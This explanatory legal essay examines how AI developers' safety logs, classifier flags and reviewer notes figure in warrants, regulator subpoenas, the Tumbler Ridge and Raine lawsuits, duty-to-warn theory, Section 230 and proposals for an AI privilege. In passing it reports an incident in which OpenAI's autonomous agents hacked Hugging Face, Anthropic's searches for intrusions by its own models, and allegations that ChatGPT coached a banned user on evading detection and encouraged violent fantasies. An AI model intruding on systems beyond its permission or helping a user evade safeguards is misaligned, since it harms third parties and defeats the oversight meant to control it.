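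Safety logs could make broad searches easier. A classifier has already sorted conversations by type of harm, so police would not need to guess the wording of a prompt. They could ask for every account in a city that the classifier had flagged for explosives during a given month. No public case has involved such a warrant, but one would make potential suspects of people whom the classifier had flagged by mistake. OpenAI could object that its policy requires police to identify the accounts, but a judge would not have to follow that policy.

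### Whether police always need a warrant

The warrant requirement rests partly on the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn argues that the Act covers chatbots because courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a company's server as electronic communications for more than 20 years. The affidavit supporting the Maine warrant also cited the Act, although Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from a template.

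That argument is weaker after Judge Corley found, in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT. She was ruling on sealed court records, however, not on whether police need a warrant. If other judges went further and held that chatbots fall outside the Act, its limits on voluntary disclosure to the police would no longer apply either. Police would also lose the Act as the legal basis for their preservation requests and many of their gag orders.

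The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, might still protect users. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location data from a technology company. The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people may lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. The majority compared location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them.

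Chatbot conversations resemble the items on that list, and many are more revealing than a calendar. But the Court ruled only on location data. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that the third-party doctrine survives, and that applying the ruling to other stored data is a prediction, not current law. Justice Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could reach even a person's Google search history.

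The ruling does not settle whether police can use a warrant to search everyone's prompts. The Court sent *Chatrie* back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Google had first given police anonymised data on 19 phones near a robbery. Officers then sought further data on all 19, and narrowed the request to nine only because Google insisted. Google then identified three users. The judge who signed the warrant had not decided which phones would be on the final list, so innocent phone owners depended on Google to object.

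### Demands for the company's own records

In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, opened an investigation into OpenAI. The coalition has 42 members, according to oracore.dev. New York's attorney general issued a subpoena on 12 June.

Several summaries list "retention" among the subjects of the subpoena to OpenAI. The term refers to keeping users engaged and bringing them back, not to data retention, according to *即将上市之际 OpenAI再收传票* (Wang, 2026), a Xinhua report relaying The Wall Street Journal. The subpoena also covers OpenAI's advertising, its handling of personal and health data, its models, its internal policies, and the activity of minors and older people. OpenAI said it would engage constructively with the states.

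California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced another subpoena to OpenAI on 1 October. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes it as part of a wider investigation into the cybersecurity risks of the company's models. The investigation covers an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry became public amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). The FTC then demanded documents from both companies, according to two October reports, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* and *The FTC demanded documents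 from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

Each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Testimony lets investigators ask about decisions that nobody wrote down, and on 26 October the FTC also demanded it from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

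### Why regulators want safety records

The mix of documents the FTC demanded makes sense if the agency is considering a deception claim, which depends on whether a company misled consumers about something that mattered to them. Marketing and privacy policies contain the company's public promises, and incident reports, access logs and reviewers' notes can show whether it kept them. If a developer advertised continuous monitoring, for example, a record that its classifiers had been off for eleven months would be more useful to the agency than any user's chat.

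Florida's attorney general filed a civil suit on 1 June 2026 accusing OpenAI and Altman of promoting ChatGPT while hiding serious risks they knew about. Without internal records, the state will find it hard to prove what the company knew.

Regulators also face fewer obstacles to obtaining this material. A civil agency such as the FTC cannot use a search warrant to get users' conversations from OpenAI, because warrants are for criminal investigations, but it can demand the company's policies, incident reports and statistics on flags without asking for anyone's chats. Transcripts of a developer's own agents are even easier to request when no customer took part, because the company cannot invoke a user's privacy.

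In the Hugging Face case, the platform's server records might show what the agents broke into. OpenAI's transcripts could also show what instructions the agents had, whether a monitor raised an alarm and how quickly anyone responded. California would need that information to judge whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions.

Developers' disclosures help regulators decide what to ask for. Anthropic has published how many transcripts it searched for intrusions by its models, when it found each incident and which set it initially missed. An investigator can use these details to describe the records in a request. Publishing less would make such requests harder to write, but would also give a regulator stronger grounds to suspect concealment.

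The government can also obtain safety information by making reporting a condition of doing business. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. It lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to report any malicious activity to the US government, according to a letter described by DW. Anthropic promises to notify users of government requests for their data, but that promise does not clearly cover reports the company sends under this agreement. A user might therefore never learn of such a report, and it might not appear in Anthropic's published counts.

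## Knowledge: when a flag shows what the company knew

Plaintiffs and regulators often want safety logs to prove what a developer knew about a user before an attack or a suicide. Some legal claims require that proof. Even when a claim doesn't, a jury will probably judge a company more harshly if its staff read a warning than if nobody saw one.

### Three standards of knowledge

*Actual knowledge* is what a company in fact knew. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. If one OpenAI reviewer reads a threat, a court would usually treat OpenAI as knowing about it, even if the reviewer tells nobody. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and let a jury add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this when a claim depends on intent.

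*Constructive knowledge* is what a company would have learned by taking reasonable care. Suppose OpenAI's software flagged the invented user who asked about a former employer's building, but the flag sat in a queue for three weeks because the review team was short of staff. No employee knew about the questions. A victim's lawyer could still argue that a careful company would have read them within a day or two.

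*Wilful blindness* is the deliberate avoidance of a fact that someone already suspects, and courts treat it as actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that left flags unread only because it had too few reviewers would not meet this test, but an executive who heard that the violence flags kept turning out to be real and told staff to stop opening them probably would.

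### What each record proves

| Record | What it helps to prove | How the developer might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score that nobody read | The software rated the text as likely to be harmful | No person knew, and the classifier often gives harmless text a high score |
| Flag | The company's own process had singled out this account for review | It was one of thousands, and nobody had reached it yet |
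| Reviewer's note | An employee read the conversation and formed an opinion | The employee judged the risk to be low, and gave reasons |
| Manager's decision | Someone with authority considered the case and chose what to do | The choice was reasonable given the facts at the time |

A score that no employee has read is the hardest of these to classify. A plaintiff could argue that if a company lets a classifier block requests automatically, it already treats the score as reliable enough to act on and should not be able to call it meaningless in court. But knowledge ordinarily requires a person to understand something, and a score is only an estimate. If one in 500 flagged users goes on to commit violence, there is a 99.8% chance, based on the flag alone, that a given flagged user will not. The dispute matters much less under the constructive standard, because the plaintiff can argue that the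 company should have read the conversation.

A reviewer's note usually shows that somebody knew what the user had written, but not that they knew what the user would do. A person can read a detailed fantasy about a shooting and reasonably take it for fiction, so the reasons in the note matter as much as its existence. The reason a manager gives for a decision can also reveal a motive. "The conversation does not meet our criteria" and "this would look terrible in the press" might lead to the same decision, but they would affect a jury very differently.

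### The Tumbler Ridge account

The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting involve every kind of record in the table. OpenAI has confirmed that its misuse-detection systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account about eight months before the attack, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The company banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). About a dozen employees had reviewed the account, and some recommended reporting it to law enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

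Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI found the second account only after the police released her name.

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September, and the government of British Columbia sued in October. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the September complaints and OpenAI's denials. *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (ABC News, 2026) covers an amended complaint, filed publicly on 8 December after a judge refused to seal most of the chats it quotes. The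 table separates what OpenAI has acknowledged from what the plaintiffs have yet to prove.

| Event | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, June 2025 | Its systems detected the account, and it banned the user | The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Review | The activity did not meet the threshold for a police referral | The Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP |
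| Decision | It did not tell the police, and Altman has apologised for that; political and public relations factors played no part | The global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and Altman ratified the decision |
| Second account | It did not know about the account until after the attack | Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about the ban, and it coached her on avoiding detection |
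| ChatGPT's answers | The plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively | ChatGPT gave advice on firearms and encouraged her fantasies of mass violence |

The dispute is over who made the decision and why. The September complaints accuse Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone reporting to him, of making it. They allege this "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs think it is true but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and said the investigators report to Kwon. As Bond quotes him, Kwon did not address whether investigators recommended a report. Emails and review notes from June 2025 could probably settle both questions.

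OpenAI's knowledge of the second account is less clear. According to the plaintiffs, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that OpenAI had deactivated her previous account over violent content. Any employee who read that message would have recognised a banned user, but the plaintiffs do not appear to claim that anyone read it. Their better argument is that OpenAI had constructive knowledge, because a company that bans someone for planning violence should expect the person to come back, and should check. Whether OpenAI could have spotted her depends partly on what the accounts had in common, such as a device, phone number or payment card, and the public reports don't mention any such link.

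### From knowledge to a duty

American law generally imposes no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, even on a person who knows about the danger. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court confirmed that a plaintiff who wants an exception must first identify a source for the duty, usually a special relationship between the defendant and either the victim or the attacker.

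The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later limited therapists' liability by statute to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

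A claim for negligent failure to warn would extend this reasoning to OpenAI. The plaintiffs would argue that the company had a private and continuing relationship with Van Rootselaar, employed threat-assessment specialists, and had the information those specialists needed. They would use the flag and the reviewers' notes to show that the danger was foreseeable, and the alleged recommendation to show what a careful professional would have done. An internal recommendation is unusually useful because the plaintiffs would not have to rely only on outside experts, whom OpenAI could accuse of hindsight.

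The relationship is harder to establish. A therapist examines the patient and takes responsibility for treatment, whereas OpenAI's reviewers saw text from someone they had never met. The published accounts of the June chats describe scenarios of gun violence but no threat against a named person. A rule limited to identifiable victims might therefore not help the families unless a court accepted, for example, a small town's only secondary school as specific enough.

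Negligent undertaking avoids some of these problems because the duty comes from the company's own conduct. Someone who takes on work that protects other people must do it with reasonable care. Under the usual formulation, the victim must also show that the careless work increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed the victim, or that someone's reliance on the work led to the harm. Here the undertaking would be OpenAI's system for finding and assessing violent users, and the flag would prove that OpenAI had begun that work in this case.

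The plaintiffs might argue that the ban increased the danger because it taught Van Rootselaar to hide her intentions without alerting anyone who could stop her. OpenAI could answer that Tumbler Ridge was no worse off than if the company had never looked for violent users. Reliance is also difficult to prove, since the RCMP could hardly have depended on a monitoring system from which they had received no reports. The theory matters for other developers even if it fails here, because under it the legal duty would come from monitoring itself.

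In California, a defendant is liable for aiding and abetting only if it actually knew about the specific wrong and gave substantial assistance, so constructive knowledge is not enough. The June records are the plaintiffs' best evidence of knowledge, but they also show that OpenAI cut off the account. The assistance alleged after the ban came through an account that OpenAI says it did not know existed.

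On any of the negligence theories, the families must also prove that a call to the RCMP in June 2025 would probably have prevented the attack in February 2026. The eight-month gap helps OpenAI on causation and supports its view that nothing was imminent in June. But it also means the police would have had more time to investigate if they had known.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are there, beyond the reach of a California subpoena, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the claim in a motion that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's. This makes sense for evidence about causation, but the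 evidence about what OpenAI knew belongs to OpenAI, whose headquarters are in California.

The duty question also arises in Canadian law. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a party owed no duty to a woman injured by a guest who drove home drunk. One reason was that there was no finding that the hosts knew, or should have known, that he was too drunk to drive. The court added that even if the harm had been foreseeable, the hosts would have owed no duty, because they had merely failed to act.

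OpenAI has also asked the American court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal obligation to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company denies having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". The unredacted motion became public on 7 December 2026, and reports from that week mention no ruling on dismissal.

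In a Florida lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also denies a duty to warn, and it further argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The June review makes that second argument much harder to use about Van Rootselaar's first account, but it does not affect the argument about duty.

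The logs also contain some of OpenAI's best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that, after several safety responses, she complained about the new versions and said she would use another company's model. It says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

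Those figures could not be established without stored conversations, but the plaintiffs can use them too. Each of the 1,800 refusals indicated that she wanted something the system shouldn't provide. OpenAI can argue that a refusal is an automatic response, not a report to staff. The plaintiffs can reply that a careful company would have made sure someone was told long before the total reached 1,800. A 90% fall in use also doesn't mean that she stopped, and the amended complaint quotes a conversation from the day of the attack.

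### Raine v. OpenAI and the unread score

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. Their complaint relies on moderation scores and does not describe a team of reviewers arguing over his account.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, yet the system never ended a conversation or alerted his parents.

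More than half of the 377 flags had a confidence of 50% or less, so OpenAI could reasonably call many of them weak evidence on their own. The 23 flags above 90% are harder to dismiss together, because that many mistakes on one teenager's account would be unlikely unless the software kept making the same error, perhaps by misreading a story he was writing. Here, too, the scores are more useful together than separately, which is the reason developers give for storing them.

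It also matters when the scores were calculated. If OpenAI's servers calculated and stored them during the conversations, they show what its systems had detected while Adam was alive. If someone produced them later by running his chats through the same software, they show only what OpenAI could have detected, which would still support a claim that OpenAI should have known.

The Raines don't need to prove that any employee knew about Adam, because their claims include design defect. Under California law, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. They can argue that a chatbot is defective if it can detect that a teenager is suicidal but is built to keep talking, even if nobody looked at the scores. Courts are still deciding whether chatbots count as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*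 (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over another company's chatbot move past the first stage.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

### Whether a company is safer not looking

Developers have reason to worry about these cases because reviewing conversations gives a company knowledge, and knowledge can create a duty or make an existing one more demanding. If that is true, and a company that never reviews conversations avoids these effects, then a developer's cheapest policy is to review fewer of them.

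Human review gives a developer actual knowledge, at least of what the user wrote, but automated scoring may not. A developer that wants less actual knowledge could therefore keep its classifiers and employ fewer reviewers. Unopened flags would then accumulate, and they would be good evidence for a claim that the developer should have known.

OpenAI has asked the court whether that knowledge creates a duty. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which arose from an Islamic State attack in Istanbul, the Supreme Court said it knew of no duty requiring communication companies to cut off customers after discovering illicit use. That claim was brought under a federal terrorism statute, and it did not involve a team that had examined the attacker's own account. But the decision suggests that knowledge matters mainly after a court has found a duty on other grounds, when it helps to show that the company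 breached that duty.

Avoiding monitoring protects a developer less than the argument assumes, because negligence covers what a company should have known. *Tarasoff* applied to therapists who should have recognised the danger, although the later statute is narrower. Wilful blindness applies to a developer that reduces its monitoring because it suspects what it would find, and an internal memo recommending fewer reviews to limit legal exposure would be strong evidence of that. A design-defect claim does not require proof that the developer knew or should have known of the danger.

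The user often has another copy of the evidence. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his phone. If the developer had kept no records, it would still have faced the same quotations, but with nothing of its own to put them in context.

Some laws do reward a company for not looking. Providers must report child sexual abuse material only once they have actual knowledge of it, and the statute expressly does not require them to search for it. A provider that never searched would have far fewer reports to make. OpenAI searches anyway, so legal exposure is evidently not the only thing that determines how hard a company looks.

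The financial question is whether monitoring prevents enough harm to make up for the evidence it creates. With average damages held constant:

expected liability = number of attacks × chance that the company loses each lawsuit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten users a year would carry out attacks if nobody reviewed their conversations, and that the developer would lose 10% of the resulting lawsuits. It should then expect to lose one lawsuit a year. If review prevents three attacks but the records double the chance of losing each remaining lawsuit to 20%, the expected number of losses rises to 1.4. If review prevents six attacks instead, it falls to 0.8.

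| Attacks prevented, out of 10 | Chance of losing at which monitoring breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 8 | 50% |

Monitoring can increase a company's legal costs even while it saves lives. This is most likely when reviewers find dangerous users but the company rarely acts on the findings. Such a company can either act more often or monitor less. Courts and legislators have good reason to make acting on the findings less expensive.

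Good records can also lower the chance of losing a case. A company that took reasonable care is not negligent merely because it failed to predict the harm. If a note shows that a trained reviewer read the whole conversation, consulted a specialist and explained why the risk seemed low, the company could win a case it would have lost with a blank file. A note that says only "dismissed" would help much less.

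According to ABC News, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that legal risk deterred OpenAI from sharing what its monitoring found. They say the company didn't alert the RCMP because it would have had to turn over logs of ChatGPT coaching a teenager, "exposing the company to catastrophic liability". OpenAI denies that public relations influenced the decision. Some of the most damaging conversations the plaintiffs describe also took place on the second account, after June 2025, so fear of those logs cannot explain the decision. Still, any developer whose model has helped a dangerous user has an incentive to withhold the logs, because they contain both the user's threats and the model's answers.

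### How Congress dealt with the problem in 1996

Early internet companies faced a similar dilemma over defamation. *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) concerned a newsletter that an outside contractor had published through CompuServe's online service without CompuServe reviewing it first. A federal court in New York compared the company to a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or has reason to know what is inside, and ruled in CompuServe's favour.

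Four years later, Prodigy lost a similar argument in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* because it moderated its message boards. An anonymous user had accused a brokerage firm of fraud on one of them. Prodigy had published content guidelines, used software to screen for offensive words and appointed people to supervise the boards. A New York state court decided that this control made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, and a publisher can be liable without knowing that a particular statement is defamatory. Together, the two cases gave companies a reason to moderate less.

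Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. Its main provision bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that the immunity applies even after a company is notified of a defamatory post. The court reasoned that liability based on notice would discourage companies from investigating, since every investigation would produce more notice. AI developers now describe almost exactly the same dilemma.

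Section 230 may not protect developers, because ChatGPT writes its own answers. The immunity covers information from *another* content provider, and the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces. A developer could reply that the model only recombines the user's prompt and text written by other people. That argument is fairly persuasive when ChatGPT corrects the spelling in a user's letter, but much less so when it gives the user new advice.

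The user's own messages are more clearly someone else's information, but a failure-to-warn claim may still fall outside the immunity. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a victim to sue a networking site for models after two men used it to find women, lured them to fake auditions and raped them. The court reasoned that a duty to warn users would not have required the site to remove or edit anything. OpenAI could point out that Internet Brands had learned about the men from an outside source, not by moderating users' posts. If a developer's own monitoring supplied the knowledge, liability would bring back the incentive that Congress tried to remove.

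The provision on good-faith removal might have helped if Van Rootselaar had sued over her ban, but it does not address a decision not to call the police. Canada has no equivalent of Section 230, so this part of the argument would probably no longer apply if the cases moved to British Columbia. Some people would instead keep the safety records out of court.

### The cost of reporting too many people

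A developer afraid of being sued for not reporting a user could send the police every conversation that worries its reviewers, but most of the people it reported would be harmless. Suppose reviewers examine 100,000 accounts a year for signs of violence, and ten of the users will later attack someone. The table compares two invented rules for deciding whom to report.

| Rule | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that concern a future attacker |
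|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 of 10 | About 2,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Loose | 9 of 10 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,110 |

The looser rule identifies one more attacker but also reports about 8,000 more innocent people to the police. Some would be novelists or angry teenagers, and others would be in a mental health crisis, when an unexpected visit from armed officers can be dangerous. The police would also have five times as many reports to read, so they might give less attention to a report about a real attacker. People who expected ChatGPT to report them might stop confiding in it, including some it would have persuaded to seek help.

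Privacy law also limits what a company can tell the police. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception lets a company voluntarily hand over a conversation when it believes in good faith that the danger cannot wait. That exception fit OpenAI's old emphasis on imminent threats, but it does not easily cover a vague worry about what somebody might do next year.

Under the rule OpenAI described in 2025, human reviewers examined conversations in which a user seemed to intend to hurt others. If they found an imminent threat, the company "may contact law enforcement", according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Global News reported that OpenAI did not refer Van Rootselaar to police because it had not identified "credible or imminent planning". OpenAI's April 2026 wording of the rule left out the word "may".

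The change in how reviewers apply the rule probably matters more than the wording. In *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*, O'Leary (2026) told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to name a target, a means and a time. O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that under the new protocol the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

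That sentence reassured the Canadian government, but it is awkward for OpenAI in court. American evidence rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, though plaintiffs can sometimes use it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was feasible. The letter is dated 26 February 2026, 16 days after the attack, but Global News quotes O'Leary as saying that OpenAI had begun improving the criteria "several months ago". If the looser criteria were already in force before 10 February, the plaintiffs can ask why nobody applied them to violent users OpenAI had recently banned.

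Solomon made a similar request in March, asking OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Such a review could find another dangerous user whom the old criteria had missed. OpenAI would also be deciding each case a second time, and every reversal would document a person it had once decided not to report.

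OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). Better detection might have exposed Van Rootselaar's second account, but it also requires the company to keep some information about everyone it bans. After another attack, a plaintiff could cite the promise as evidence of what OpenAI had undertaken to do.

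Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving these decisions to the companies. Marple told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". A law could set the reporting threshold instead, and protect companies that followed it in good faith. Legislators would then have to decide how many harmless people companies should report to the police for each attack the reports might prevent.

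## Privilege: whether any rule keeps these records out of court

A privilege lets someone withhold relevant evidence from a court. Confidentiality is a weaker protection because the other side can use a record to win the case even under a protective order. Courts can compel people to disclose diaries and conversations with friends, however private, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*.

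TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes the case of a teenager who was suing four social media companies over his mental health. In October 2024 he asked ChatGPT what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement, and the companies' lawyers later obtained his chat history. If he had asked his own lawyer the same question, privilege would normally have let him withhold the exchange.

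Users would like privilege to cover what they tell a chatbot, and developers would like it to cover what their staff write about users. Both usually have difficulty claiming it because no lawyer took part.

### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He used Claude to write reports on the arguments he might make in his defence. He had lawyers, but they had not suggested this. The FBI arrested him that November and seized 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

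In *United States v. Heppner*, the defendant claimed attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. He also claimed work product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation. The federal judge, Rakoff (2026), rejected both claims.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that this alone defeated the attorney-client claim. He also thought Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, which says it cannot give any, though he called this a closer question. Work product protection failed because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

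The provider's terms did count against the criminal defendant's claim to privilege in *Heppner*. Rakoff found that the exchanges were never confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, trained on them, and might disclose personal data in disputes even without a subpoena. In support, he also quoted Judge Stein's remark from the copyright litigation that OpenAI "retains" users' conversations in the normal course of business.

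Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed his lawyers' advice into Claude, he had waived the privilege that already covered it, meaning he lost that protection by disclosing the advice. This may be the most damaging part of the opinion for users, because under it a chat can not only fail to be privileged but also end a privilege that already exists.

Heppner would have lost even if Anthropic had stored nothing, because Claude would still not have been his lawyer. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) agrees with the result but argues that Rakoff should have ruled on that ground alone. It points out that Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar terms, and lawyers store privileged documents on such services without losing the privilege. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a defendant who used an AI translator to talk to a lawyer might lose a protection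 that a richer defendant with a human interpreter would keep. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends the ruling. The papers disagree about whether typing a secret into an AI system is more like telling it to someone, which discloses it, or saving it in a file, which does not.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions that the decision left open, including whether a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would change the result. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude might have counted as their agent.

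### Rulings that protected chats

Other judges have given more protection to people who use AI to prepare their own lawsuits. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan magistrate judge protected the AI material of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* quotes the judge calling AI programs "tools, not persons".

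That description matters because the two protections are waived differently. Disclosure to almost any outsider can waive attorney-client privilege. Work product protection usually survives unless the disclosure reaches an adversary or makes it much more likely that an adversary will get the material. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) applied the work product rule to Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer without a lawyer. She accepted that AI companies collect and store what users type, but compared them to Gmail and held that storage does not end all expectation of privacy.

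She also barred Morgan from putting his employer's confidential documents into mainstream AI tools. The two rulings are consistent because work-product protection depends on whether an opponent is likely to see the material, while the employer was entitled to keep its documents from any unauthorised outsider.

Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, is the most useful of these decisions for developers because the subpoena went to OpenAI. The plaintiffs in a business dispute sought the prompts, uploads and answers that John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer, had used to write his court filings. Fischer found *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena. A user's work product claim can therefore block access to the provider's copy, at least in a New York state court and if the user learns of the subpoena in time. Inner City Press (2026) reported that defence lawyers in a New York criminal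 case asked a judge in June to quash a government subpoena to OpenAI on similar grounds.

ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn’t Written for ChatGPT* explains the 2026 decisions by who used the AI and why. People acting as their own lawyers won, and Heppner, who had lawyers but used Claude without their direction, lost. A Texas ruling in June fits this explanation less well. Companies generally cannot represent themselves in court, yet the judge protected ChatGPT conversations by a non-lawyer at a company, Tate Group Automotive, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant’s AI* attributes this partly to a state rule covering material prepared "by or for a party", which the court thought broader than the federal standard. But the federal rule for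 civil cases uses almost the same words, as Dominguez Braswell noted, so other courts could adopt the reasoning.

None of these rulings protects ordinary chats. The hypothetical ChatGPT user who asked about a former employer's building was not preparing for a lawsuit, so work-product protection would not cover the questions.

### The proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman suggested in an interview with The Atlantic, reported by Business Insider, that society might want "some version of AI privilege". In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats, he wrote in a post that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor" (quoted in White, 2025, *The “AI Privilege” Delusion*). OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* states that the company is advocating for this kind of privilege with policymakers, but with an exception that would let automated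 systems keep monitoring for serious misuse.

The best argument for the proposal is that it would encourage candour. People who fear that their questions will end up in court may not ask them, and some cannot afford to ask a professional instead. *Against an AI Privilege* (Robbins, 2025) rejects this argument. Robbins argues, in words Rakoff quoted, that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. A chatbot owes no such duties and has no licence that could be revoked.

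The International Center for Law & Economics objects on more practical grounds that it is hard to justify hiding chats from a court while the developer reads them for training or advertising. People might also run damaging material through a chatbot just to make it privileged. A credible privilege might therefore require that developers be unable, or legally forbidden, to read the protected conversations.

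OpenAI's exception for automated monitoring is hard to reconcile with that condition. If a classifier flagged a privileged conversation, legislators would have to decide whether the flag was also privileged and whether a reviewer could read the text. California law offers a precedent, since its psychotherapist privilege does not apply when the therapist reasonably believes that the patient is dangerous and that disclosure is necessary to prevent harm.

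Who could waive the privilege would matter as much. If it belonged to the user, as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, Adam Raine's parents could probably waive it as his representatives and use his chats as evidence in their suit. The Tumbler Ridge victims could not waive the attacker's privilege, so unless the law made an exception for violence, they might lose their best evidence, and OpenAI would benefit from a rule meant for its users.

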